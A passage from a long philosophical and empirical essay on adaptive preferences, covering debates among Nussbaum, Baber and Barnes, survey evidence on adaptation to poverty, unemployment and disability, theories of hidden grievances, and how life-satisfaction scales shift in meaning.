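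She makes the same point about the women in Andhra Pradesh who began to demand clean water after a government programme. Before the programme, they probably did not know that anything could change. It's hard to imagine them saying then that they liked dirty water or enjoyed being malnourished.

That seems right about water, but it is less convincing for preferences about roles and relationships. A woman who eats last may have considered the alternative and judged it shameful. If she later changes her mind, we still can't tell what she would have chosen earlier. Information may also do more than reveal options. As Begon recounts in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Nussbaum discusses educational videos that an Indian women's organisation made to widen women's sense of what they could do. Nussbaum says we would not call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house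 all day. She concludes that those who praise such programmes already rely on a view about what is valuable.

Nussbaum is less committed to the language of preference than Baber's criticism might suggest. She qualifies Vasanti's "preference" to put up with abuse with the words "if that's what we should call it". Her main point is that social policy should not give this attitude the same role as a preference to protect one's bodily integrity. Baber could agree, since she wants policy to give Vasanti better options, not to supply her with abuse.

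Baber also discusses surveys that ask whether a husband is justified in beating his wife in certain situations. In Rwanda, 96% of women said he could be. Baber suggests that many respondents were reporting the local rules, though their answers can look like acceptance of their own mistreatment. Someone who has never encountered another moral code may not distinguish between what the rules allow and what is right.

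As evidence, Baber cites how fast women's answers can change. Between 2003 and 2013, the share of Nigerian women who said wife-beating was acceptable fell from 44% to 21%. In Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice, while women who worked for pay were often no less likely than other women to accept it. Baber thinks education and wealth make people aware of how others live.

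The figures fit her explanation, but they also fit a real change in values, which schools and wealth could also cause. They are clearer evidence against the idea that deprivation fixes people's attitudes for good. Even a woman who sincerely approves of the rule may not want her own husband to follow it.

### What lay people think

In *Adaptive Preferences* (2023), experimental philosophers also gave members of the public a story about a woman who endures domestic violence, and asked what they thought of her attitudes, what she should do, and who was to blame. Respondents often thought that she had adapted to her situation, but they tended to see her attitudes as rational and free, and as a reflection of who she was.

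These respondents mostly disagreed with some theorists' view that a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational or lack autonomy. Their answers did not differ with the cultural setting of the story. This is mildly reassuring, because it gives no sign that people judged a woman more harshly for living in another culture.

A survey of opinion can't show whether such a woman is really free, though. The respondents also showed some tendency to blame the victim, and their gender and political orientation affected these attitudes. If people who defend an abused woman's rationality out of respect for her say only that she chose freely, others may conclude that the violence is partly her fault. Defenders can avoid this by saying, as Baber does, that she chose sensibly among options nobody should have had to face.

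### Women elsewhere are not dupes

The feminist philosophers Uma Narayan and Alison Jaggar object to treating women in other countries as dupes of their culture. Critics often make this complaint about the capability approach. As Begon reports the charge, the approach wrongly classes third-world women's preferences as adaptive and disregards their agency, although its supporters pride themselves on being feminists.

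Baber's example is Nussbaum's claim that Jayamma seemed to lack the idea of herself as a person with rights. Baber calls this highly speculative, because Nussbaum had not discussed personhood or rights with Jayamma or the other women she describes, and had inferred Jayamma's thoughts from what she put up with.

Baber also suspects a double standard. She says she would choose beatings over destitution, and she thinks many comfortable observers would admit to the same choice if they were honest. She compares the women of Andhra Pradesh with working-class Americans who demand jobs in coal mines. These Americans probably don't prefer mining to work in green energy, but they doubt that anyone will offer them green energy jobs. If their caution is realistic, it is hard to call the same caution a deformity in the women of Andhra Pradesh.

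The critics can reply that Nussbaum's focus on opportunities and Khader's procedure both leave room for people's own choices. But a government or charity can respect people's choices and still insult them in how it explains those choices, and it is worse if officials then use the explanation as an excuse not to listen.

Assuming that everyone wants the same things can also be disrespectful. Baber believes that nearly all the women in these examples prefer the conditions she and her readers would consider better. But a woman who knows about other ways to live and values her place in a traditional household could find it as presumptuous to be told that she secretly prefers another life as to be told that her preferences are deformed, because both claims replace her account of herself with an outsider's theory.

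### Barnes on disability

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises the objection from respect on behalf of disabled people, many of whom say they value their lives as they are. Barnes argues that Nussbaum's approach would dismiss this testimony, as Begon explains. On Barnes's reading, Nussbaum has to regard a physical disability as the lack of a basic good such as bodily health. On that view, a disabled life is worse than a similar life without the disability, and someone who prefers it must have adapted to misfortune.

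If many people flourish without some capability, capability theorists must either take it off their list or say that those people's judgement is unreliable. Barnes expects them to do the latter. Their reasoning would then be circular, because the list would rest on the agreement of people with reliable preferences, and people would count as having reliable preferences only if they agreed with the list.

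Barnes proposes a different way to decide whose preferences to trust. We distrust an abused wife's acceptance of her marriage because it arises from how somebody treats her, but we don't distrust a woman's preference for being a woman, even if being one makes her life harder, because her sex is a fact about who she is. Barnes places disability with sex and sexuality, so she thinks we should believe people who say they prefer to be disabled.

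Begon accepts much of this criticism of Nussbaum but thinks disabilities differ. Deafness, blindness and dwarfism exclude people from important opportunities mostly because others have designed society without them in mind. If average adult height were four feet, dwarfism would not be a disability. But changing buildings and other people's attitudes will not remove chronic pain or severe paralysis.

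She also denies that deaf and blind people lack the capability to use their senses. Using one's senses need not mean using all five. Barnes quotes someone who describes a world of touch, full of beauty and incongruity, and tells sighted readers that they "do not realise how many things are tangible". Deaf people who ask for sign-language education, rather than compensation for being unable to hear music, therefore aren't rejecting anything on the list.

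To escape the circle, Begon argues that people should have had the chance to exercise a capability before their opinion of it counts, but they need not value it. A monk who joins a strict order after living in comfort can tell us something about how much comfort matters. A woman who has never been allowed to own anything is less able to tell us that property is unimportant.

This is a fairer condition, but it still treats some disabled people's views as weak evidence. A person with severe lifelong paralysis has never had an important capability, so her judgement that she flourishes without it would not help to decide what belongs on the list. Begon insists that this casts no doubt on her rationality. The condition is harder to apply to someone who becomes paralysed at thirty. She formed her present view without the capability, but she has lived both with and without it, and it would be odd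 to trust her less than someone who has experienced only one of these lives.

Most hearing people have never lived as deaf people, so their belief that deafness is a tragedy also comes from limited experience. How far disabled people's reported wellbeing recovers is an empirical question, but nobody should start by assuming that disabled people are mistaken about their own lives.

### What defenders can concede

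Most of these defences concern what is good for the contented person, or what she has reason to do. Bruckner argues that her preference can give her real reasons for action, and Terlazzo argues that it can be good for her. None of this conflicts with the argument that the employer still owes the worker 4.

Breakey thinks adaptive preferences deserve respect when we ask what a person consents to, but he concedes that they don't when we decide how to distribute resources and opportunities to others. A preference that made sense in one woman's circumstances gives us little reason to think another woman should share it. A woman in an illiberal society may sensibly give up the idea of a career, but if she then says careers are wrong for all women, including her daughters, Breakey thinks she has fallen into sour grapes.

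His concession is about other people's opportunities, while the worker is making a claim for himself, but the same reasoning applies. Low expectations may have been good for the worker while his employer was refusing to pay, but they don't give the employer a reason to keep refusing, because the refusal is what made them useful.

Someone who thinks justice is only a matter of welfare cannot concede so much. Begon observes that for welfarists, people's interests directly determine their entitlements. On their view, her distinction between well-being and justice adaptive preferences therefore disappears. If the contented worker really has all the welfare he could get from the money, a welfarist can point to no other fact about him.

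Welfarists who follow Baber can reply that the worker would still choose 8 over 4, so he would be better off with 8. But Baber acknowledges that her theory does not by itself settle who should be better off, or at whose expense. If somebody else would benefit more from the extra 4, a utilitarian would have a reason to give it to that person, whoever had earned it. And if the worker changed as deeply as the Stockholm hostages did, and would turn down the extra money even with full information, Baber's reason for paying him would no longer apply.

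A utilitarian could still defend a general rule that employers must pay what they owe. Jeremy Bentham, whom Breakey discusses, thought the law should protect people's expectations, because they suffer when they fear losses and when they are disappointed. This is a good reason to pay workers who are counting on their wages, but it doesn't apply directly to a worker who no longer expects his. The utilitarian would have to appeal to effects on other people, such as workers who would feel less secure if employers could get away with not paying, and would have to accept that the contented worker himself has no complaint.

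## Whether deprived people are in fact contented

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum disagree about what is wrong with the contentment of deprived people, but they all assume it is common enough to matter. Statisticians as well as philosophers should worry about the contented worker if such contentment is common. If it is rare, satisfaction scores will usually reveal deprivation, and the problem is mainly philosophical.

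Surveys can measure both how satisfied people are and whether their satisfaction recovers after their situation gets worse, and the two are easy to confuse. A woman whose rating of her life falls from 8 to 7 and stays there has not adapted, but she is still fairly content. A woman whose rating falls from 5 to 2 and then rises to 3 has adapted a little but is still miserable.

### People who become poor

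The best evidence on recovery comes from panel surveys, in which the same people answer questions year after year. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used a German panel in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. Their sample had 53,867 adults, who answered for an average of about eight years between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median.

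The researchers compared each person's ratings in poverty with the same person's ratings at other times, so a cheerful temperament or a lasting habit of choosing high numbers could not distort the results. They also controlled for age, marital status, employment and other circumstances. A person just below the poverty line rated her life 0.138 points lower than when she was not poor. If her income was half the poverty line, the difference was about 0.35 points (0.138 + 0.5 × 0.429), similar to the fall after separating from a spouse.

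To look for adaptation, they took about 8,100 cases in which they could see someone become poor, and grouped the ratings by how long the person had been poor. These are the differences from the same person's ratings before poverty:

| Time in poverty | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | −0.225 | −0.142 | −0.291 |
| 1 to 2 years | −0.247 | −0.277 | −0.227 |
| 2 to 3 years | −0.218 | −0.172 | −0.252 |
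| 3 to 4 years | −0.247 | −0.283 | −0.216 |
| 4 to 5 years | −0.271 | −0.208 | −0.305 |
| Over 5 years | −0.207 | −0.313 | −0.128 |

If people got used to poverty, the numbers would move towards zero further down the table, but for the sample as a whole they barely change. Women recover somewhat after five years, but this recovery is driven by women who were 60 or older when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suspect a link to widowhood. Fewer than 300 of about 4,600 spells of poverty among women lasted that long.

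Clark and colleagues also checked whether they had missed signs of adaptation. People might have been getting used to poverty while becoming poorer, so that the two effects cancelled out, but accounting for the depth of poverty made no difference. The people who adapt best might also escape poverty soonest, but the pattern was the same when the researchers dropped the shorter spells of poverty. It also held when they changed the poverty line in several ways.

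They conclude that the "happy slaves" in their data are not so happy. This is fair about recovery, but less so about the level of satisfaction. Satisfaction falls by only about an eighth of a standard deviation in the first year of poverty. Someone who would otherwise rate her life 7, roughly the sample average, would rate it about 6.8 in poverty. Her rating doesn't recover, but few people who saw it would guess that she was poor. The estimate for more than five years in poverty is also too imprecise to rule out a recovery of about half the initial fall.

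More importantly, the test for adaptation leaves out everyone who was already poor when the panel first interviewed them. It covers people who can remember something better, unlike Jayamma, the brick carrier, who had never had a better job. The German results are therefore good evidence against the idea that people who lose an adequate income soon stop minding, but they provide little evidence about the lifelong habituation that Sen and Nussbaum describe.

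*Poverty and Well-Being* (2013), a working paper on 42,500 people in Germany between 1992 and 2010, reports that people who have been poor are less satisfied even when they are no longer poor. We would expect the opposite if poverty mainly lowered aspirations. The invented worker who has come to regard 4 as good enough should be delighted with a wage of 8. However, poverty can also leave people with debts or bad health, which might outweigh any pleasure from exceeding a low aspiration.

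### Smaller changes in income

People do seem to get used to many ordinary changes in income. Clark and colleagues cite an analysis of the same German panel by Rafael Di Tella and others, who found that people adapted completely to income changes within four years. Andrew Clark had earlier found that employees in Britain who stayed in the same job got used to a change in pay within a year. These results are consistent with the findings on poverty, because most changes in income are not falls into poverty, and many are rises.

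In *Are One Man's Rags Another Man's Riches?* (2005), Tania Burchardt used up to ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to test whether people with the same current income were equally satisfied with it when their past incomes differed. People appeared to get used to rises in income, but much less to falls.

If so, satisfaction scores will often fail to reflect improvements, as when the invented worker's aspiration rose with his pay. But if his pay falls from 8 to 4, he is likely to mind for a long time. Burchardt's evidence covers only a decade, and it concerns satisfaction with income rather than with life, so it doesn't show how aspirations change over a lifetime or between generations.

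### Losing a job or becoming disabled

People who lose their jobs stay dissatisfied. In the German data, unemployment lowered life satisfaction by 0.683 points (0.833 for men and 0.532 for women), about five times as much as being just below the poverty line. Clark and colleagues controlled for poverty, so most of this drop cannot come from having too little to live on. They also report earlier findings that people who have been unemployed for years are no more satisfied than people who have just lost their jobs.

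In a 2004 study of more than 24,000 people in Germany, the psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues found that the satisfaction of people who became unemployed did not fully return to its earlier level, even after they found new work. Unemployed people are therefore unlikely to become so contented that a government tracking satisfaction scores would overlook them.

The findings on disability are more mixed. *Adaptation to disability*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, describes Lucas's later study of two national panels. He followed 679 Germans for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their satisfaction fell substantially in the first year and recovered only partly. People with more severe disabilities ended up less satisfied, and changes in employment and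 income did not explain these results.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, analysed the same British panel with a different statistical model and found more recovery. They estimated that people regain about 30% to 50% of what they lose, depending on how severe the disability is, though they call their calculations illustrative. At 50%, someone whose rating fell from 7 to 5 would later recover to 6. This is considerable adaptation, but the remaining loss would still show up in a survey.

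*Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, another study of British data, finds that people's ratings of both their lives and their health fall sharply when a disability begins and then recover somewhat, but the ratings of their lives recover more. Like the colostomy patients, people can apparently become happier with their lives while still recognising that their health has got worse. Barnes's objection still applies, since a recovery is no evidence that disabled people are mistaken about how well they live.

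### Slum residents in Calcutta

Researchers have to go beyond panels in rich countries to study people who have been poor for most of their lives. For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001) interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, in brothels where they did sex work, or on the street. On average, they were slightly dissatisfied with their lives as a whole but satisfied with most parts of them.

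The blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012) quotes ratings from the psychologist Martin Seligman's book *Authentic Happiness*. On a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 is neutral, poor respondents rated their lives 1.93 and students at Calcutta University rated theirs 2.43. The poor respondents rated their own morality 2.56, food 2.55, family 2.50, friends 2.40 and income 2.12.

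Sen thought that deprivation might not show up at all in a measure of utility. In Calcutta it did, since the poor were less satisfied than the students and, among these parts of life, gave income the lowest score. But the gap was half a point, which is modest for such an enormous difference in living conditions. Anyone who had only the food score of 2.55 would see no reason to send food, even though a person can reach that score by expecting little as well as by eating well.

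Biswas-Diener and Diener suggest a third explanation, that their respondents got much of their satisfaction from strong social relationships. That would not be adaptation, since people can value their families whatever they earn. The blog post offers some support for this explanation, since it concludes that homeless people are happier in Calcutta than in Fresno, although the United States is a far richer country.

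This was a small study of three very different groups, and the researchers interviewed each person face to face. It also includes no earlier ratings, so we cannot tell whether anyone's aspirations had fallen.

### Women's pay and women's satisfaction

The closest real counterparts to the invented worker are the employed women in *Relative Deprivation and Working Women* (1982), a study by the American psychologist Faye Crosby based on interviews with about 400 people in Newton, Massachusetts. These women earned less than men in jobs of equal standing but were no less satisfied with their jobs. They believed that employers treated women in general unfairly, but they did not believe this had happened to them.

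These women still had an idea of fair pay, but they may have lacked the evidence to apply it to their own case, because one woman may earn less than one man for many reasons. Crosby and colleagues tested this explanation in 1986 by giving male students pay figures from an imaginary company that discriminated against women. The students noticed the discrimination more readily when they saw all the figures together than when they saw them one comparison at a time, and employees usually see fewer figures than the students did in either case.

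Learning what other people are paid can also change how much a woman considers enough. In *Overworked and Underpaid* (1984), the psychologist Brenda Major and colleagues let students decide in private how much to pay themselves for a task. Women took less than men for the same work, but the difference disappeared when participants could see what others had taken. The women's low aspirations, which would be easy to mistake for settled preferences, lasted only until they could compare their pay with other people's.

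*Job Satisfaction and Gender: Why Are Women So Happy at Work?* (Clark, 1997) uses data on about 5,000 employees from a 1991 national survey to show that women in Britain were more satisfied at work than men. Women had worse jobs by most ordinary standards, and differences in their jobs and in what they valued about work did not explain their higher satisfaction. Clark proposed that they expected less. He did not measure expectations directly, but he found no gap in satisfaction among the young, the highly educated, professionals, or people in workplaces where most employees were men. Women in these groups probably had expectations close to men's.

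If Clark was right, the gender gap in job satisfaction should shrink as women come to expect more. Colin Green and colleagues found in *Paradox Lost* (2018) that it had largely disappeared from British data. That fits his explanation, though women's jobs had changed as well. In *Explaining the Gender Gap in Job Satisfaction* (2020), Paul Redmond and Seamus McGuinness still found a gap across 28 European countries. It disappeared when they accounted for what people wanted from a job, because women cared more than men did about interesting work and having time for life outside work.

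On one reading, this removes the puzzle, because women wanted different things from work and got them. But a woman may want a job with short hours because she expects to do most of the housework, and that preference could itself be an adaptation to an unequal arrangement at home. Redmond and McGuinness's statistics cannot separate these possibilities because they are based on what women want now.

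### Do disadvantaged people defend the system more?

According to system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 1994, people are motivated to see the social arrangements they live under as fair and legitimate, and not just to put up with them, even when those arrangements harm them. This belief makes life feel more predictable and less unjust.

Jost and colleagues predicted from this that people at the bottom of a system would, under some conditions, defend it more strongly than people at the top. People at the bottom face the sharpest conflict between their own interests and a belief in the system, and defending it relieves the discomfort. The prediction applies cognitive dissonance, the idea Elster borrowed from Festinger, to a whole society. In 2003 they reported supporting evidence from American surveys. For example, people with low incomes were more likely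 than people with high incomes to say that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard.

Mark Brandt tested the prediction on a much larger sample in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013). He combined two long-running American surveys with the World Values Survey, about 150,000 respondents in total, and asked whether people with less income or education, or from groups with lower status, had more trust and confidence in government and other institutions. In general they did not. Many of the differences were close to zero, and where there was a clear difference, the people with higher status often had more confidence.

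Defenders of the theory can say that trusting the government is not the same as believing that inequality is fair. But Salvador Vargas-Salfate and colleagues measured belief in a fair system more directly in 19 countries in 2018, and people of higher status again held it more strongly. In a 2020 study in China by Wenqi Li and colleagues, people with less income and education defended the system more, while people who *felt* that they ranked low defended it less. Poor people who do not see themselves as low-ranking may be the most likely to approve of the system.

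The bold prediction therefore does not hold up well as a general rule, but the more modest claim could still be true. Suppose 70% of the rich and 50% of the poor think the distribution of income is fair. The poor approve less than the rich, contrary to the prediction, but half of them still accept a distribution that may be unjust to them. The surveys of illness in India left open a similar possibility.

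Believing in the system is also different from being satisfied. A man who thinks that society rewards merit may conclude that his low wage is his own fault, and feel worse for it. His survey answer would show his discontent, but he would make no claim on his employer.

### Friendly contact without equal treatment

Tamar Saguy and colleagues produced something like reshaping in a laboratory. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), they randomly assigned students to pairs of small groups and let one group in each pair divide course credits between the two. Before that, the groups in some pairs talked about what they had in common, and those in other pairs talked about how they differed.

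After talking about what they had in common, both groups liked each other more and paid less attention to the inequality between them. The groups without power also expected the others to share the credits more fairly, but the groups with power kept as large an advantage as they did after the less friendly conversations.

Because Saguy and colleagues assigned the conversations at random, we can be fairly confident that the friendly ones raised the expectations. But the inequality was artificial, lasted less than an afternoon, and concerned only course credits. They also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel to see whether the same thing might happen outside the laboratory. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer and were less inclined to support social change. A survey taken at one time cannot show which came first, since people who are less angry may find it easier to make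 Jewish friends.

Later work confirms the pattern but suggests that it is weak. In 2023, Nils Reimer and Nikhil Sengupta combined 98 studies of more than 200,000 members of disadvantaged groups. More contact with advantaged groups went with slightly less perceived injustice and slightly less support for collective action and for policies to repair past wrongs, with correlations of about −0.07. In a quarter or more of the studies, the relationship was reversed. Friendship can evidently also make people more aware of an injustice, for instance when a friend from the advantaged group is willing to talk about it.

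The disadvantaged students in the experiment expected more than they got, and did not come to want less. If surveyed before the credits arrived, they might have reported high satisfaction, and a day later much lower satisfaction. The timing of a survey can therefore matter as much as who is surveyed.

### Lukes, Scott and Kuran on silence

All this research depends on people telling an interviewer what they think. Political theorists disagree about what to infer when people say nothing or say they are content.

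In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes criticized political scientists who looked for power only in open conflicts. Their method implies that if nobody objects to a policy, nobody has exercised power over anyone. Lukes replied that the most effective use of power may be to prevent grievances by shaping what people believe and want until they accept their place in the existing order.

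It is hard to prove that deprived people are contented when the evidence is that they don't complain. Lukes accepted that a theorist has to give grounds for thinking people would have wanted something else. One of his examples came from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar air pollution. East Chicago passed a law against it in 1949, but Gary, which a single steel company dominated, didn't pass one until 1962. The comparison suggests that the company's power kept the issue off the agenda. It is weaker evidence that Gary's residents didn't mind the pollution, since they may have minded but thought it useless or risky to complain.

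The political scientist and anthropologist James Scott thought that this second explanation was usually the right one. He lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village from 1978 to 1980, when combine harvesters were taking work from poor villagers. The poor rarely protested openly, but they slandered the rich behind their backs, stole small amounts of rice and quietly withheld their labour. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott called what subordinates say in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say among themselves the hidden transcript. A researcher who hears only the public transcript will think people are contented even when they are not.

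Scott distinguished a "thick" version of the view he was attacking, in which subordinates believe that the social order is just, from a "thin" version, in which they believe only that it is inevitable. He thought the thick version was false except in unusual conditions, such as when subordinates can expect to gain power themselves, or when their masters isolate them so completely that they cannot talk to one another. He found the thin version more plausible but objected to it too, because people who have never seen another society can easily imagine their own turned upside down.

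In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explains how a great deal of discontent can go unnoticed and then appear all at once. He uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition there must be before she joins in.

Suppose ten workers all resent their employer. The first will complain whatever the others do. The second and third will each complain once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first worker complains alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. Now suppose the second worker has an argument with his foreman and becomes willing to complain after only one other person. He joins the first, which is enough for the third, whose complaint is enough for the fourth, and so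 on until all ten are complaining. The other nine resent the employer no more than before, and each still needs the same number of others to complain first.

Kuran applied this model to the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe. He cites a survey from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which only 5% of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. If most people hide their discontent, even the discontented will underestimate how many others share it.

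### Telling hidden grievances from missing ones

Lukes and Scott make different predictions, at least for clear cases:

| What researchers could observe | If people are hiding a grievance | If they have not formed one |
|---|---|---|
| Private talk among equals | Complaint and mockery | Little complaint |
| Anonymous answers compared with face-to-face ones | Much more discontent when anonymous | About the same |
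| The danger of speaking disappears, but people learn nothing new | Detailed complaints appear quickly | Little changes at first |
| People learn about alternatives, but speaking is still dangerous | Private opinion changes little | Private opinion changes |

Researchers can create the second row's conditions with a list experiment. They read three harmless statements to half the workers and ask each worker only how many apply to him. The other half hear the same three statements plus "My employer treats me unfairly." If the first group's average is 1.4 and the second's is 2.0, about 60% of the workers have the grievance, although nobody has revealed his own answer. If only 20% admit to it when asked directly, about 40% of the workers are hiding it.

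In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in 2015 and estimated that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, less than ten percentage points below the share who said so openly. People under a repressive government are therefore not always pretending. Their support may still depend on what the government allows them to hear, which is closer to Lukes's worry than to Scott's. A list experiment works only if people trust that the researchers can't identify them.

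By these tests, James Curry's account of slavery supports Scott, because enslaved people hid from white visitors what they said among themselves. The women in Andhra Pradesh, whose discontent followed a government programme, are closer to the case in the last row of the table. But the programme may also have made them less afraid to speak, and nobody had recorded what they said to one another before it began.

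Mill's distinction between the abuse of power and the power itself suggests that a person can also hide one grievance and never have formed another. A wife may complain to her sister every day about her husband's temper but never question his right to decide where they live. Scott would point to the complaints she keeps from her husband, and Lukes to her acceptance of his right to decide.

Kuran's theory also suggests how grievances that people hide can disappear in the next generation. If everyone who objects to a custom keeps quiet about it, their children will grow up without hearing the case against it, and may sincerely approve of what their parents only pretended to approve of.

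## What changes when a satisfaction score changes

Suppose the underpaid worker rated his life 6 last year and rates it 9 this year. The survey shows the same three-point rise whether his circumstances have improved, he feels better in the same circumstances, he has lowered his aspiration level, or he is only using the numbers differently.

### Eight ways to get over a setback

Psychologists often compare adaptation to the way our senses adjust to light or noise. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, argue that this comparison fits only one of at least eight ways in which people regain their old level of wellbeing after something bad happens. The worker, whose wage stays at 4 throughout, can illustrate all eight:

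| Form of adaptation | What might happen to the worker | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming immune | He no longer feels the cold in his unheated room. | His feelings |
| Remaining unaffected | He feels the cold, but it doesn't influence how he rates his life. | His judgement |
| Downplaying | He minds the cold and tells himself to shake it off. | His judgement |
| Putting it in perspective | He reflects that his father earned even less. | His standard of comparison |
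| Developing new preferences, values or habits | He comes to care more about his friends and less about what money buys. | His wants |
| Identifying with the condition | He thinks of himself as a poor man and takes pride in it. | His idea of himself |
| Preventing bad events | He moves somewhere cheaper and stops running out of money. | His circumstances |
| Being shielded by others | His sister pays for his heating. | His circumstances |

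If he moves or his sister helps him, his life has become easier and a higher score correctly reflects this, but his employer has still paid him nothing extra. In the other six cases, his circumstances have not changed. The higher score is still true if he sincerely judges his life to be better, but it does not show whether he has been paid.

A score can also reflect the worker's judgement accurately but his feelings poorly, as when he is cold and miserable every evening and doesn't let this influence his rating. Klausen and colleagues mention that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman regarded people's tendency to play down past unpleasantness as a bias and preferred measures that don't rely on looking back.

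Interviews with older people show how much work can go into such a judgement. One care home resident told Klausen and colleagues that she was doing well, though it wasn't the same as being at home. She missed going abroad, but her daughters-in-law took her out in the car. Seda, a Bosnian woman, remembered how frightened she was as a child when her mother screamed at her for cooking a meal by herself, but she now felt proud of the meal. Klausen and colleagues think her new view is the better one, since the meal was something to be proud of. The worker's thought about his father is less helpful because, even if it is true, it has no bearing on what his employer owes him.

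Klausen and colleagues leave out "mere relabeling", in which a person only starts to describe himself as doing well. They think pure cases are rare, because a habit of describing your life positively will probably make you mind its drawbacks less. If so, researchers can't expect errors in how people use a scale to be neatly separate from real changes in how they feel.

They conclude that no form of adaptation is good or bad in itself. A carer who points out the nice weather may cheer up a resident, but shielding people from disappointment can also mean hiding something they need to know, as when an employer forbids his workers to discuss their pay.

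### Wrong about satisfaction, or right about the wrong thing

*Which Problem of Adaptation?* (van der Deijl 2017) separates two arguments that critics may be making when they say that adaptation makes satisfaction scores misleading. The axiological argument, about what has value, is that wellbeing can't consist only in a state of mind, because people can be happy or satisfied in bad circumstances. The epistemic argument, about what we can know, is that we can't measure happiness or satisfaction well once people have adapted. If the worker's score rises because his aspirations have fallen, he really is more satisfied, and the problem is axiological. If it rises because of a scale shift, he is no more satisfied than before, and the problem is epistemic. Van der Deijl finds support for both arguments in Sen.

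He considers the epistemic argument the more serious threat to measures of subjective wellbeing. One reason to agree is that it applies even to hedonists, who think wellbeing consists only in pleasant experiences. They can reject the axiological argument by insisting that a deprived person who is truly happy is doing well, but they still need to know whether she is truly happy.

### Comparing memories with earlier answers

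One way to look for scale shifts is to ask people to rate their past satisfaction and compare their answers with the ratings they gave at the time. Suppose a woman rates her life a 6 two years in a row, but in the second year she remembers the first as a 4. Perhaps her life has improved by two points, and she now gives a 4 to the kind of life she used to give a 6. Or perhaps she has forgotten how satisfied she was.

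In the first four years of the German panel survey, people rated both their present satisfaction and their satisfaction a year earlier. The correlation between the remembered ratings and those given at the time was only 0.5, where 1 would mean that the two moved exactly together. In two rounds of the British panel, people said whether they were more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same, and these answers had a correlation of only 0.22 with answers on the numerical scale. Scale shifts could explain both figures, but so could bad memory. People may also infer what the past was like from a theory, such as that their efforts must have succeeded.

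A migration lottery offers a partial check on migrants' memories of where they used to stand. New Zealand chooses by lottery among Tongans who apply to move there, so winners and losers should be similar on average. Two to five years later, Steven Stillman and colleagues asked both groups to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from the poorest people to the rich. Moving had typically raised the winners' incomes a good deal, yet they placed themselves no higher than the losers did. They did, however, place themselves 0.75 steps above where they remembered being in Tonga. The losers' answers suggest where the winners would have placed themselves had they stayed, so the winners' higher incomes seem not to have raised their placement because they now used the ladder differently.

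This ladder measures wealth, though, and the migrants had moved to a country where "rich" means something else. We can't assume that people's ratings of their lives shift in the same way.

Asking the worker directly whether he is more satisfied than before can help to distinguish a scale shift from a change in aspirations. If his pay and aspiration have both risen by 2, his honest answer is no. If he is more satisfied but now uses the scale more strictly, he can honestly say yes even though his score is the same.

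Fabian, a wellbeing researcher at the University of Warwick, calls scale shifts "scale norming". He tested for them in a sample of 277 people and a representative sample of 1,050, using a design meant to make memory errors an unconvincing explanation. He found widespread scale shifts in both samples. People could say their lives were getting better even when they gave the same score from year to year.

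The ends of the scale may be one cause. Someone who rates her life 8 and expects it to keep improving has few higher numbers left, so she may keep answering 8 and use it to mean a better and better life. The same could happen at the bottom, where someone who has already answered 1 has little room to report that things have got worse.

### Asking people what their numbers mean

Researchers can also ask people how they chose their answers. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* that statisticians usually assume the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 means as much as going from 7 to 8. Statisticians also assume that scores are comparable between different people and for the same person over time.

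*What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* draws on interviews with 100 UK residents and reports systematic violations of all three assumptions. Many people never used the top of the scale, few described its steps as equal, and major shocks appeared to change what the numbers meant to them. The interviews still supported earlier findings that the scales measure something real.

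Fabian discusses an interviewee with long COVID whose satisfaction scale had shifted. She could still see that her life was worse than before, so in his view the illness had changed how she reported her satisfaction, not how she judged her life. A researcher who assumed that her scores had a fixed meaning would have concluded that she had adapted.

He also thinks that real adaptation takes more effort than researchers assume. He gradually got used to losing his hair, but an interviewee who could not have a child had to work through her grief and find another outlet, such as emergency foster care. Her satisfaction may have recovered because she had made a different life for herself.

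We can't infer from interviews with 100 people how often scales shift in a whole population. People may also invent reasons for an answer they gave without much thought, though Fabian says only a couple of interviewees seemed to do this.

### Rating imaginary people

To compare how different people use a scale, researchers can ask them all to rate the life of the same imaginary person. They might describe a man with a steady but badly paid job and a close family. Suppose Ann rates his life 5 and her own 6, while Beth rates his life 8 and her own 7. Beth gives herself the higher score, but she thinks she is doing worse than the man, while Ann thinks she is doing better than him. Researchers call these descriptions vignettes and use them to adjust people's scores. The economists Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues observe that most work on self-reported wellbeing implicitly assumes that everyone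 uses the scale in the same way.

In a 2004 study, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for seventy years. Respondents also rated how much say several imaginary people had, including a man who had no clean water, could not vote and suffered in silence. When King and colleagues used these ratings to adjust the answers, the Mexicans ranked higher. Many of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below the imaginary man's.

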